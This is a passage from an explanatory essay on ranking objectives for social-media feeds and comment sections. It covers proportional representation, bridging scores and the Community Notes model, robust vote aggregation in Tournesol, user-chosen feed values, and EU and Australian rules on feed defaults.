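The largest change was on a question about how campus administrators had handled the protests. Ranking by engagement left 31% of participants without a comment they approved of, and GreedyCC reduced this to 4%. The first stage never needed more than two comments, as one would expect if opinion about the protests fell into a few camps. Representation also improved among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants, although the JR constraint did not use political labels.

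These prices overstate the true price of JR. The classifier's own lists satisfied JR on every question, so the true price there was exactly 1. The loss of about 11% arose because GreedyCC starts from scratch without checking whether the top-scoring list already satisfies JR. A platform could run that check first, but would then lose the further drop from 5% to 2%.

The classifier left the fewest people out, which is surprising because it never sees a vote. Revel and colleagues suggest that respectful, reasoned comments may appeal to a wider range of groups than comments chosen to suit three political camps. Participants voted on only a small share of the comments, however, and Remesh predicted the other votes. Revel and colleagues also caution that if both these predictions and the classifier favour longer comments, the agreement between them may mean little.

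All the results depend on those predictions, which the researchers counted as approvals when the probability of agreement was above one half. They also reordered old comments, which no one read in the new order. The test therefore shows that a more representative list was possible with a small loss of score, but it does not show that readers would find the discussion better or respond to it in the same way.

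### Who counts as a voter

Revel and colleagues leave open whether n should include everybody on the platform or only those who saw the post. The choice matters because the threshold is n/k. If four people who never approve of anything are added to the twelve-user example, the threshold rises from 4 to 5.3. R's five members are then too few to have a claim, and a, b, c satisfies JR. If most users don't react to posts and a platform counts them as approving of nothing, it could meet the requirement with almost any list.

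In *Equality of Voice*, Chakraborty, Patro and colleagues (2018) estimate what silent users would prefer. They treat lists that everyone sees, such as Twitter's trending topics, as elections repeated every few minutes. In their data from July 2017, an average of 0.052% of users voted in each election by using a hashtag, and nearly two thirds of those cast more than one vote. The data contained only 1% of American tweets, so true participation was higher, but voters were still plainly a small minority of users.

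Their method infers each user's ranking of the candidate hashtags, mainly from the experts the user follows and the hashtags those experts use. It then applies the single transferable vote to these rankings. With K places on the list and n users, a hashtag wins a place once it has ⌊n/(K + 1)⌋ + 1 votes. Any surplus votes pass to those voters' next choices. If no hashtag reaches the quota, the one with the fewest votes drops out and its votes pass to its voters' next choices.

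Under this rule, any group with at least q × n/(K + 1) members who all rank the same set of items above everything else gets at least q of those items (if the set has that many). This threshold is lower than the one for JR. If the twelve users rank their own group's posts above all others, L gets two places because its seven members exceed 2 × 12/4 = 6, and R gets one.

In a test with 300,000 users, the method gave over 70% of them at least one hashtag from their inferred top ten, whereas Twitter's own list did so for fewer than half. A simpler rule that counted only the first choice of every user, including silent users, also passed 70%, so most of the gain seems to have come from counting everyone rather than from transferring votes. The test used the same inferred preferences to choose the hashtags and to judge the results, which favours both methods.

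### Groups united by hostile content

A group can be cohesive regardless of what its members agree on. If d and e are abuse aimed at L, the five members of R are still a cohesive group above the threshold. A rule that protects minorities regardless of what they stand for will therefore protect some that most people would rather not hear from.

JR itself gives less reason for this worry than it might seem. It requires only that at least one member of R approve of something on the list, not that the list include d or e. The list a, b, f satisfies JR without either of them, because three members of R approve of f and the other two are too few to have a claim. A platform that scores posts for civility will prefer such a list. This works only if enough of the group also approve of something harmless, and more proportional rules offer less protection, as with PAV, which would still show d.

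The size threshold also keeps out groups that are small but very active. On Twitter, methods that counted only active users' votes sometimes selected extremist hashtags that, Chakraborty and colleagues estimate, over 90% of users would have disliked. The transferable vote selected none of them. But the threshold falls as the list grows. In one of their examples, 22 of 100 users put an extreme item first and the other 78 put it last. The item loses when there are two places to fill, because the quota is 34, but it would win with four places, because the quota would fall to 21. In a comment section that shows fifty comments, a group of 2% of users is large enough to have a claim under JR.

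A platform can also remove abusive posts before ranking, since JR governs only the choice among eligible posts. I think this is right for threats and incitement, but it leaves the hard decision to whoever judges what is abusive. Revel and colleagues cite research showing that civility classifiers disproportionately flag comments in African American English and comments about encounters with racism. This bias is one of their reasons for wanting a guarantee of representation.

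A further reply is to let people vote against posts. Reddit and Stack Exchange already rank by upvotes minus downvotes, but this doesn't solve the original problem. In an example from *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2025), this method fills all ten places with posts that 60 voters like and the other 40 feel neutral about, although the 40 have ten favourites of their own. The researchers propose two ways to count votes against posts while keeping the selection proportional.

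In the symmetric model, keeping an opposed post off the list benefits a user as much as showing an approved one, and PAV counts both towards each user's total. Suppose everyone in L opposes d. The best list for the twelve users is then a, e, f. R gets e, which nobody opposes, and L loses b because blocking d already counts as a benefit to L. If L opposes e as well, the best list is a, b, f, and two members of R again have nothing. That is a good result if d and e are abuse. But the votes, and therefore the list, would be the same if d and e were requests for a bus route that L doesn't want to pay for.

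The asymmetric model separates the right to block from the right to representation, so users who succeed in blocking a post keep their claim to posts they like. Opponents reduce a group's "effective size" and impose a "virtual tax" that makes the posts they oppose more expensive for supporters to buy. A minority with unpopular views is therefore still at a disadvantage.

Other proposals put conditions on the power to reject. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern and colleagues, 2025) lets a group block an item that all its members disapprove of only if the group is large enough and flexible enough about the alternatives. *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) describes a feed for residents deciding how to spend public money, in which a person can reject a proposal only after supporting two others. This makes it harder to take part only by rejecting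 proposals, but a majority with two favourites could still reject everything a minority proposes. Its designers have so far tested the ranking only on simulated voters.

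## The case for content approved across opposing groups

Proportional representation gives each large enough group something it likes, whatever the other groups think of it. If L's favourite post insults R and R's favourite insults L, showing both posts satisfies justified representation (JR) but may leave everybody angrier. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) argue that ranking should instead reward content valued by people who usually disagree, which they call bridging.

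Ovadya and Thorburn's argument for bridging, which means favouring content that opposing groups both approve of, is mainly about incentives. People compete for places in feeds because attention brings money and power, so a ranking objective affects what they write as well as what others read. Ranking by engagement often rewards attacks on the other side. People who write online messages for politicians report that they need inflammatory language to compete, and good-faith attempts to communicate across a divide get crowded out. Ovadya and Thorburn compare bridging to a subsidy that offsets the harm divisive posts do to everyone else.

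Researchers still dispute how far social media causes political hostility. The case for favouring content approved across opposing groups can hold despite this uncertainty, because it requires only that ranking influences what people post. The European parties that complained about Facebook's 2018 ranking weights felt that the weights had influenced what they posted.

Bridging aims to build mutual understanding and trust across divides, not to make everyone agree, so it leaves room for productive conflict. It also differs from simply showing people more posts from the other side, which can make relations worse. A post that both sides approve of may work better because a reader who sees someone like them endorse an opponent's point has a reason to reconsider it. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that the evidence for this effect is limited.

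### Scoring a post by its least favourable group

The simplest formula is the diverse-approval score from the campus-protest test, the lowest approval rate in any group. Revel and colleagues call it maximin diverse approval:

score of post i = min over groups g of (members of g who approve of i) / (members of g)

A common variant multiplies the groups' approval rates instead of taking the lowest. For the twelve users, with L and R as the groups, the two formulas give:

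| Post | Approval in L | Approval in R | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 7/7 | 0/5 | 0 | 0 |
| d, e | 0/7 | 5/5 | 0 | 0 |
| f | 3/7 | 3/5 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

Post f ranks first, although a, b and c each have more approvals. Both formulas give the two groups equal weight regardless of size. The minimum applies the egalitarian standard to groups, and the product is Nash welfare with groups in place of individuals. The two formulas can rank posts differently. For example, a post with 50% approval in both groups ranks above one with 90% and 45% under the minimum, but below it under the product.

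Both formulas give the other five posts a score of 0, so neither can rank them. If the platform breaks the tie by number of approvals, the list consists of f and two of L's posts, and two members of R still approve of nothing on it. Diverse approval, like a count of approvals, scores each post separately.

A post can also score highly without bridging a divide. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that puppy videos would win approval from all sides without improving political discussion. A platform can deal with this by using the score only to choose among posts about public affairs.

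### Votes, inferred viewpoints and text

The term "bridging" covers methods that rely on different kinds of evidence. Some count votes from groups that the system has identified. One project's "bipartisanship leaderboard" listed Twitter users whose posts got likes from both self-described Democrats and self-described Republicans. Polis, an online consultation tool that has informed digital policy in Taiwan, instead sorts participants into two to five clusters by how they vote on one another's statements, then highlights statements with support in every cluster.

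Other methods infer a position for each person from past ratings instead of sorting people into groups, then look for items that people with distant positions rate highly. Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, works this way.

A third approach uses software to assess posts instead of collecting votes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested several rankings on real feeds during the 2024 American election campaign. One moved posts up if Google's Perspective classifiers detected qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another, called "Diverse Approval", asked a language model whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post valuable.

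Text classifiers can score a post before anyone has reacted to it. But they measure qualities that may go with approval across groups, not the approval itself. A calm, carefully reasoned case for banning abortion might score well on reasoning and still have almost no support among supporters of abortion rights. Evidence that one of these methods works is therefore only weak evidence that the others do.

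### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began in 2021 as a Twitter feature called Birdwatch. Users write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The platform at first published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. A partisan majority could meet that standard by itself, and in February 2022 the company replaced it with a model that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe:

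predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here u is the rater and n is the note. The terms account for different reasons why somebody might rate a note as helpful:

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of this rater compared with others.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, each a positive or negative number. Their product is positive when both are on the same side, and negative when they are on opposite sides.
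- i_n, the note intercept, is whatever helpfulness the other terms leave unexplained.

The system finds the numbers that best reproduce the ratings, so people who tend to rate the same notes the same way end up with similar values of f_u. It uses no labels for who is on the left or the right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that μ is 0.3 and all raters are equally lenient. Half have a viewpoint of +1 and half −1. With plenty of ratings, and leaving aside the penalties described below, four notes would come out as follows:

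| Note | Helpful ratings from the + side | Helpful ratings from the − side | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Lopsided | 100% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Evenly liked | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Unanimous | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.7 |

If nine tenths of the people who rate the one-sided note come from the + side, 90% of its ratings are helpful, which would have been enough under the old rule. Its intercept is still only 0.2, because the viewpoint term accounts for the difference between the sides. Wojcik and colleagues therefore treat i_n, which shows how a note would do with a neutral rater, as a measure of helpfulness across viewpoints.

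In this example the intercept depends on the average of the two sides' approval rates, so the lopsided note scores higher than the evenly liked one, whereas maximin diverse approval would reverse them. X limits the resulting slant by also requiring f_n to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If the model put L at +1 and R at −1, the average approval rate would be 0.51 for post f and 0.50 for post a, so f would come first only narrowly.

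In survey experiments, Wojcik and colleagues found that people of different political affiliations considered the notes this model selected more helpful than those a supermajority rule selected. The notes also made people less likely to agree with misleading claims, and Twitter users who saw them shared the posts they were attached to less. In a later comparison, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) asked ten independent evaluators to judge 160 notes, half from before the change of rule and half from after it. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Raters of notes also answer a fairly narrow question about whether a correction helps, so the formula's success with notes doesn't show that it would order a whole feed well.

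### What the penalties and the threshold do

The fitting procedure penalises large values, with a weight of 0.15 on the intercepts and 0.03 on the viewpoint factors. This matters most when a note's ratings come from one side only. Suppose everyone who has rated a note has a viewpoint of +1 and calls it helpful. With μ at 0.3, the remaining 0.7 could come from the note's quality (i_n) or its slant (f_n). Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy, the total penalty is smallest when f_n is five times as large as i_n, at about 0.58 and 0.12. More ratings of the same kind barely change this. The intercept can rise much further only if raters on the other side also find the note helpful.

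To be published, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40, as well as meeting the limit on f_n and some other conditions. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that this threshold is also a demand for volume. The penalty has the same effect as giving every note about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness at the start. Let k be the number of real ratings and r̄ their average after subtracting μ, each rater's leniency and the viewpoint term. Then

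i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

The number of ratings a note needs to reach 0.40 rises steeply as r̄ falls towards the threshold:

| Average residual helpfulness, r̄ | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.42 | 180 |
| 0.40 or less | No number is enough |

The unanimous note in the example needs 12 ratings to qualify, and the lopsided one needs 72. The evenly liked note, whose r̄ is exactly 0.40, never quite qualifies.

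Requiring many ratings makes it harder for a few lucky or coordinated early ones to get a note published. Oddly, it also means that a favourable rating can lower a note's score. If the model predicts that a rater will give a note 0.3 and they choose "somewhat helpful", which counts as 0.5, they like the note more than expected. But their rating enters the average as only the difference, 0.2, and the average has to stay above 0.40, so the rating can pull a note that is just above the threshold below it.

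### Notes that stall for lack of ratings

Only about 9% of notes on X are ever published, and they appear an average of 26 hours after the post they correct. Laprevotte rebuilt the core model and found 529,847 unpublished notes that met every condition except the 0.40 threshold. In 33.7% of these, r̄ was already high enough and the note needed only more ratings. Most of these notes will probably never get enough ratings. Among those at least 180 days old, 44.3% had received no ratings from established raters after the first day, and 68.8% had received none after the third.

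Laprevotte tried a different rule to find out whether notes like these deserve publication. It publishes a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong, on both sides of the viewpoint axis, as the evidence for five notes X has already published, and if the note could withstand one more strongly negative rating. On 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule added 35,945 to those X had published.

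X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate notes, which gives a fairly independent check. They rated the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the notes that X published and the new rule did not, and 90.8% for all the notes X published. The current threshold therefore excludes many notes that are about as good as some it admits. Laprevotte's rule added better notes than simply lowering the threshold did, but it also makes it easier for coordinated accounts to promote a note.

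A shortage of raters also explains most of the gap between languages. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that X published 7.76% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85% of all notes in its data. Greek notes typically had about half as many ratings. After adjusting for this, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%. Of the ten language communities examined, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after the adjustment.

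### Does all disagreement fit on one line?

X gives each rater and each note a single number for viewpoint, and says this avoids overfitting. But two people can vote for the same party and disagree about whether to trust public health agencies or mainstream newspapers. If both like a note about vaccines, the note has bridged a disagreement that a left-right axis can't represent.

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model with different numbers of viewpoint factors and measured its error in predicting ratings it had not seen:

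| Viewpoint factors | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.289 |

A second factor reduces the error by a further 6%, and a third adds almost nothing. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, the second factor no longer helped, so the improvement reflects a real pattern. They interpret the first factor as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions, partly because notes on Ukraine and COVID have the most extreme values on the second.

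There is better evidence that a second axis exists than that it measures institutional trust. In a further test, the researchers estimated raters' positions without using any notes on COVID or Ukraine, and those positions still predicted how people rated notes on both topics. The second axis therefore probably doesn't just reflect a note's subject. But the axis found in this test did not clearly match the one they call institutional trust.

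Notes that divide raters on the second axis are much less likely to be published. Among notes that barely divided raters politically and had at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of the fifth that divided raters least on the second axis, but 11.7% of the fifth that divided them most. The most divisive fifth also have low intercepts in the two-factor model, so the same rule would still reject them. But the single-axis model represents them as weakly polarised notes of modest appeal, and doesn't show that people at one end of the second axis consider them helpful.

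X could require agreement across both axes, which would be stricter than the current rule, or across either one, which would be more permissive. X can't settle this by improving its predictions, because the choice depends on what kind of disagreement a note should have to overcome.

### What happens once a note is visible

X keeps collecting ratings after it displays a note, and raters with different viewpoints often stop agreeing that the note is helpful. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) tracked 43,782 notes displayed between December 2022 and June 2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by influential users.

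Display sharply increased the number of ratings. People whose past ratings resembled the author's became more supportive, while those whose past ratings opposed the author's became more negative. Chuai and colleagues estimate that this polarisation, especially among the author's opponents, contributed substantially to the disappearances.

Some of these withdrawals may have been correct, since a note's early raters can be unrepresentative and a larger group may notice its faults. But if opponents vote a note down because it has become more visible, the platform changes the measured agreement by acting on it. A feed ranked by diverse approval could have the same problem, because a post that both sides like while it is obscure may divide them once it is at the top.

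### Controversial topics

Bridging can also reduce the visibility of whole subjects. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues applied it to 70 million links shared on Facebook. A naive version, which compared all the links with one another, raised the quality of the sources at the top of the ranking but also demoted links about controversial topics.

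Suppose the best available article on immigration has 35% approval on each side, and a mediocre recipe has 60%. The recipe ranks higher under either formula, even if no other article on immigration comes close to 35% on both sides. Publication rates for Community Notes show a similar pattern. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos used, X published 27.2% of notes on scams and fraud, but 7.4% of those on elections, 6.7% on immigration and 6.3% on Israel and Gaza.

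Milli and colleagues suggest that bridging take topics into account if a platform wants to show a range of them. The platform could, for example, compare articles on immigration only with one another, so that the one with 35% approval ranks first in its category. It would then have to decide how much of the feed to give to immigration and how much to recipes, because a bridging score can't determine that.

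This remedy seems better suited to feeds than to Community Notes. An immigration article with 35% approval may still be the best one to read on the subject, but a correction that most people on both sides reject has failed at its purpose, even if other corrections on the same subject got even less approval.

### Moderates and minorities

Within a topic, bridging may favour people in the middle. Revel and colleagues give the example of a platform for fans of two basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks. The only posts that interest both groups might be about Kadeem Allen, who has played for both teams. Ranking by diverse approval would fill the page with posts about him, though hardly any fans came to read them. The political equivalent would be a page of moderate comments and none from people who hold stronger views.

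Ovadya and Thorburn reply that diverse approval doesn't require agreement. A socialist could find a conservative's post fair and informative and still reject its conclusion. How well this answers the objection depends on what the platform asks its users. Raters on Community Notes say whether a note is helpful, which they can do without sharing its author's politics. A like can mean either respect or agreement, so a platform that relies on likes will probably favour the political middle more.

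Another reply is to accept that approval across groups is not enough by itself and combine bridging with a guarantee for each group, as Revel and colleagues did with JR. Similarly, Tech Policy Press' *Can Social Media Bring Us Together?* describes a proposal, co-written by Thorburn, that pairs bridging with "balancing", or giving communities a fair share of attention. The proposal would also show users which communities approve of a post, so that they don't mistake a narrow group's enthusiasm for general opinion.

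The middle may also grow because raters adapt. Bertani and colleagues found that after the 2022 rule change, contributors to Community Notes split less clearly into two camps, although they rated one another more negatively. They could have begun to judge notes on their merits. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a less encouraging explanation for a similar trend they found later that year. In September 2022 the platform began to reward raters for matching a note's eventual status, and new contributors had to earn enough of these rewards before they could write notes. The proportion of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved towards the centre. Controversial posts also received relatively fewer notes.

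Neither study can rule out the effects of other changes on the platform, and a fall in measured polarisation could reflect open-mindedness, conformity or both. However, bridging does not require rewarding raters for matching the outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent after the model adjusts for their viewpoint, even if they usually disagree with the outcome. In their tests, this weighting also predicted new ratings better than X's method.

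### Which divide to bridge

Diverse approval depends on how the platform divides people up. Suppose six of the twelve users are under 40, four of them from L and two from R. The other six are older, three from each group. Four of the younger users and two of the older ones approve of f. Scoring by age instead of by L and R gives:

| Post | Approval under 40 | Approval at 40 and over | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
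| a, b, c | 4/6 | 3/6 | 0.50 |
| d, e | 2/6 | 3/6 | 0.33 |
| f | 4/6 | 2/6 | 0.33 |

The best list is now a, b, c, which gives R nothing, as does a simple count of approvals. Nobody has changed their vote. The company has decided that the gap between young and old matters more than the gap between L and R, and the formula provides no way to check whether that decision is right.

A model like the one in Community Notes doesn't need named groups, because it is fitted to find the divide that best explains past ratings. But that divide depends on who rates and what they rate. Andreou and Sirivianos found that a small minority of raters supply most of the ratings, so the most active raters have a large influence on which divide the model finds.

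Some critics think that certain divides should not be bridged. Ovadya and Thorburn report the objections that some groups have no respect for human rights, and that even destructive conflict can bring about social change. A campaign against an accepted injustice may have little support from the other side for years, and a bridging score would keep it near the bottom of the ranking during that time. Ovadya and Thorburn leave open the question of when bridging is appropriate. Measures of success can also conflict. In a study that Ovadya and Thorburn cite, one intervention made people less hostile to the other party but more willing to support violence against it.

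Opposing groups can also agree on something false or cruel. People on the left and the right may share a prejudice against a third group, and posts that express it would score well. Thorburn told Tech Policy Press that misinformation that appeals across communities might be bridging for some of the communities to which users belong. Counting more communities could expose the disagreement, but only if the platform can identify the people who would object. If it adds the targets of the prejudice to the maximin formula as a separate group, they can keep the offending posts at the bottom of the ranking, but they can do the same to any other post, however few of them there are.

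## The case for letting users or communities choose the objective

A bridging score depends on which divide the company chooses to bridge. The other objectives require similar choices, such as how many likes a reply is worth, or how much less a point counts when it goes to someone who already has plenty. People disagree about them partly because they hold different values, so more data won't produce an answer that everyone accepts. One response is that no designer should make these choices for everyone. On this view, an objective is legitimate because the people subject to it chose it, or accept the procedure that produced it.

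Each user can set the objective for their own feed, or a community can choose one together by rating content or voting on the rules.

### Seventy-eight values to choose from

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that re-ranks a user's X feed by values the user selects. They started with 145 values from six academic lists, including Stray and colleagues' list for recommender systems. They dropped those that a reader couldn't identify in a single post, then merged pairs that tended to appear in the same posts. This left 78 values, ranging from "Wisdom" and "Equality" to "Adding humor".

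A user gives each value they care about a weight between −1 and 1. The extension collects about 70 posts from the user's feed, and a language model rates how strongly each post expresses each chosen value, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). With r for these ratings and w for the weights, the score of post i is

sᵢ = Σᵥ rᵢᵥwᵥ

Suppose a user sets "Wisdom" to 0.8, "Adding humor" to 0.5 and "Spam, Reposts, Bots" to −1. A very wise post scores 1.6, a very funny one scores 1, and a very funny post that looks slightly like spam scores 0. This is a weighted sum like X's own, except that the user sets the weights and the values replace predicted clicks. X's engagement ranking still has some influence because it picked the 70 posts.

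The language model's ratings were about as good as a person's. On a sample of posts, they differed from the average of five human ratings by 0.45 points, whereas one annotator differed from the average of the other four by 0.61.

Kolluri and colleagues first interviewed 12 people who tried one of the six lists and then the full library. Ten preferred the library. In a larger experiment, 257 people spent ten minutes adjusting their feeds, 44 with the full library and the rest with a single list. Those with the library set weights on an average of about 38 values, or 49% of the total. Even the least popular value was used by 32% of them, but most values were used by fewer than half. People with a single list named something they missed in 84 answers, and the full library covered 55 of these.

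Tastes therefore seem varied enough to justify a long list. But people in both groups tended to want more cheerful and useful posts and less spam. The experiment recorded what people selected in ten minutes, so it can't show whether they would keep using the settings or be glad of them a month later.

### Sliders and written requests

MySky requires much less. It is a feed on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August 2026. Users choose where posts come from, such as accounts they follow or topics they have engaged with before, and then set the balance between predicted engagement and constructiveness.

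The constructiveness score, which builds on Google's Perspective classifiers, rewards qualities such as reasoning and penalises scapegoating and moral outrage. An angry post can still do well if it helps people relate across a disagreement. The number of users shows some demand for such a feed, but it doesn't measure how many of them have ever moved a slider.

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) lets Bluesky users describe the feed they want in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and instructions, which the user can edit. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 for relevance and removes those that score 0. The system ranks the remaining posts separately by relevance, recency and popularity, and merges the three rankings with a weighted Borda rule.

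Suppose three posts rank P, Q, R by relevance, R, Q, P by recency and R, P, Q by popularity. First place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. If the user puts 60% of the weight on relevance and 20% on each of the others, P wins with 1.4 points, and Q and R get 0.8 each. With equal weights, R wins with 1.33 points to P's 1. Only positions count, so the most popular post earns the same 2 points for popularity however many likes it has.

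Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days. They found new material and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts. Building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and while some enjoyed the work, others struggled with it. In a separate check, annotators judged 70% of posts relevant to what the user had asked for and thought the system should have excluded 7%.

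### When a community rates the content

Individual settings don't help with a comment section, where everyone sees the same list. They are also hard to use for someone who wants reliable videos about vaccines but can't tell which ones are reliable. Tournesol takes a collective approach to such problems. Its volunteers compare YouTube videos and judge which should be recommended more widely, and the project combines their judgements into scores.

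Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, one of whom belongs to the Tournesol Association, study how to combine such judgements when each person has rated only a few of a vast number of items. Raters use scales differently, and this matters more when they rate different things. In the following invented example, equal numbers of generous and harsh raters score four videos out of ten:

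| Video | Generous raters | Harsh raters | Average score | Average after stretching each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1 | Score on a common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| C | 8 | not rated | 8 | 1 | 0.83 |
| D | not rated | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1.25 |

The generous raters think C is better than B by as much as B is better than A. The harsh raters think D is better than B by twice that gap. If the two groups have the same underlying preferences, D is the best video. A plain average puts C first, because only generous people rated it. Stretching each rater's scores to the same range produces a tie, because C and D are each the best video their raters saw. Allouah and colleagues prove that reasonable methods that adjust each rater's scores in isolation can't solve this problem in general.

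Their method, Mehestan, compares raters with one another:

1. It stretches each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. It looks for pairs of videos that two raters both scored, and compares the gaps. Here the gap between A and B is 1/2 for generous raters and 1/3 for harsh ones. Averaging the ratios over all raters gives a scaling factor of 5/6 for the generous and 5/4 for the harsh.
3. It finds a similar correction for raters whose scores are all too high or too low. None is necessary here.
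4. It combines the adjusted scores for each video.

The last column of the table shows the result, with D first and the four videos evenly spaced.

Sparse ratings also make manipulation easy. If only one person has rated a video, that person determines its average and its median. Mehestan therefore combines the scores θₙ for each video by choosing the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σₙ |z − θₙ|

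The second term alone would give the median. The first pulls the result towards zero, more strongly when L is small. With L at 0.1, a lone rater who gives a video a score of 1,000 can raise the result only to 0.1, and ten raters must agree on a score of 1 to raise it to 1. Steps 2 and 3 use a different protected average, which cuts off extreme values but allows a wider range as more people take part. Mehestan gives each of these calculations a seventh of the total allowance, so no rater can change any video's final score by more than L, and a hundred dishonest raters can change it by at most 100L. The limit applies to each account, so its protection depends on how well the platform prevents people from opening many accounts.

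Allouah and colleagues also prove that Mehestan recovers preferences that everyone shares, provided that every two raters have some pair of videos they both scored differently, and that each video has more than

(8/L) × (largest gap between two videos / smallest gap between two unequal videos)²

ratings. In the example, the largest gap is three times the smallest. With L at 0.1, the guarantee requires more than 80 × 9 = 720 ratings per video, and halving L to make manipulation harder doubles the number. Fewer may be enough in practice. In simulations with 150 raters and 300 videos, Mehestan came close to the true scores unless ratings were very sparse, when too few raters had videos in common.

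This guarantee covers the case in which everybody agrees, which is the easy case for legitimacy. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method that limits each rater's influence can guarantee recovering the preferences of a mere majority. The method also doesn't protect minorities. If the twelve users in the earlier example rated every post, each score would be close to the median, and L's seven members would again put a, b and c on top.

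A community can also vote on the ranking rules instead of the content, which avoids sparse ratings because there are far fewer rules than videos. Suppose five moderators share a feed with one slider for constructiveness, and their preferred settings are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If each prefers settings closer to their own, then by the median voter theorem, 0.5 beats every alternative in a majority vote. With several sliders, there may be no combination of settings that beats all the others, a problem related to Arrow's theorem.

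### The version lawmakers favour

Legislators have mostly preferred a simpler choice, between a personalised feed and one that isn't. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that is not based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour.

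This does not require chronological order. According to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*, TikTok announced in 2023 that its non-personalised European feed would show popular local and global videos. Such a feed relies on everybody else's clicks instead of the user's own. It resembles the list a, b, c, which had the most approvals but gave R nothing.

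Australia has gone further by regulating the default feed. *My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) sets out a plan under which platforms must notify new and existing users and let them choose between a default feed that includes personalised recommendations and one that shows the friends and creators they follow. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026. Under the September draft, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (Australian Department of Infrastructure, 2026), the new duties would start 12 months after royal assent, and the minister has since announced a 12-month transition.

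GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the government has not specified the order of posts in the Australian option, which people often describe as a chronological feed. A platform might therefore be able to rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement.

A rule about followed accounts appeals to lawmakers because regulators can check it without judging what is good for people. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the plan as "giving people control". But chronological order favours whoever posts most often, so an account that posts twenty times a day gets twenty times the exposure of one that posts once. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological or non-personalised ones a "false choice", because platforms could offer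 many better designs. Field experiments have found that chronological feeds also reduce engagement.

### Do people want the feed they start with?

All these schemes require users to act, but few people use the controls platforms already offer. El Malki and colleagues observe that customisation tools stay niche while feeds optimised for engagement remain the default.

Platforms interpret users' keeping the default feed as consent. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, Meta and others have repeatedly argued that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but then engage with it less. Hutchinson replies that spending less time scrolling might be good for people. Keeping the default is also poor evidence of satisfaction, because someone who never changes a setting may be content, unaware of it or too busy. If most people keep whatever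 they are given, a chronological default would look just as popular as an algorithmic one.

Whoever sets the default therefore decides for most users. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reports that most experts wanted personalised feeds to be off until a user turned them on. The government instead wants platforms to ask each user, though it did not say in its announcement which feed people get if they ignore the notification. GeekRadar adds that the user's choice has to persist. A platform can have a good tab for followed accounts and still return users to recommendations every time they open the app.

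Asking everyone once seems a better test of what people want than either default, but it works only for a simple question, because people won't answer 78 questions in a pop-up. A more practical way to offer variety is to let people pick feeds that others have made. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, suggests that a news organisation could run a feed of verified reporting, a university could run a feed of research, and communities could run their own. Users would only need to judge whether they like a feed, and could leave it if they didn't.

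### Effects on people who did not choose

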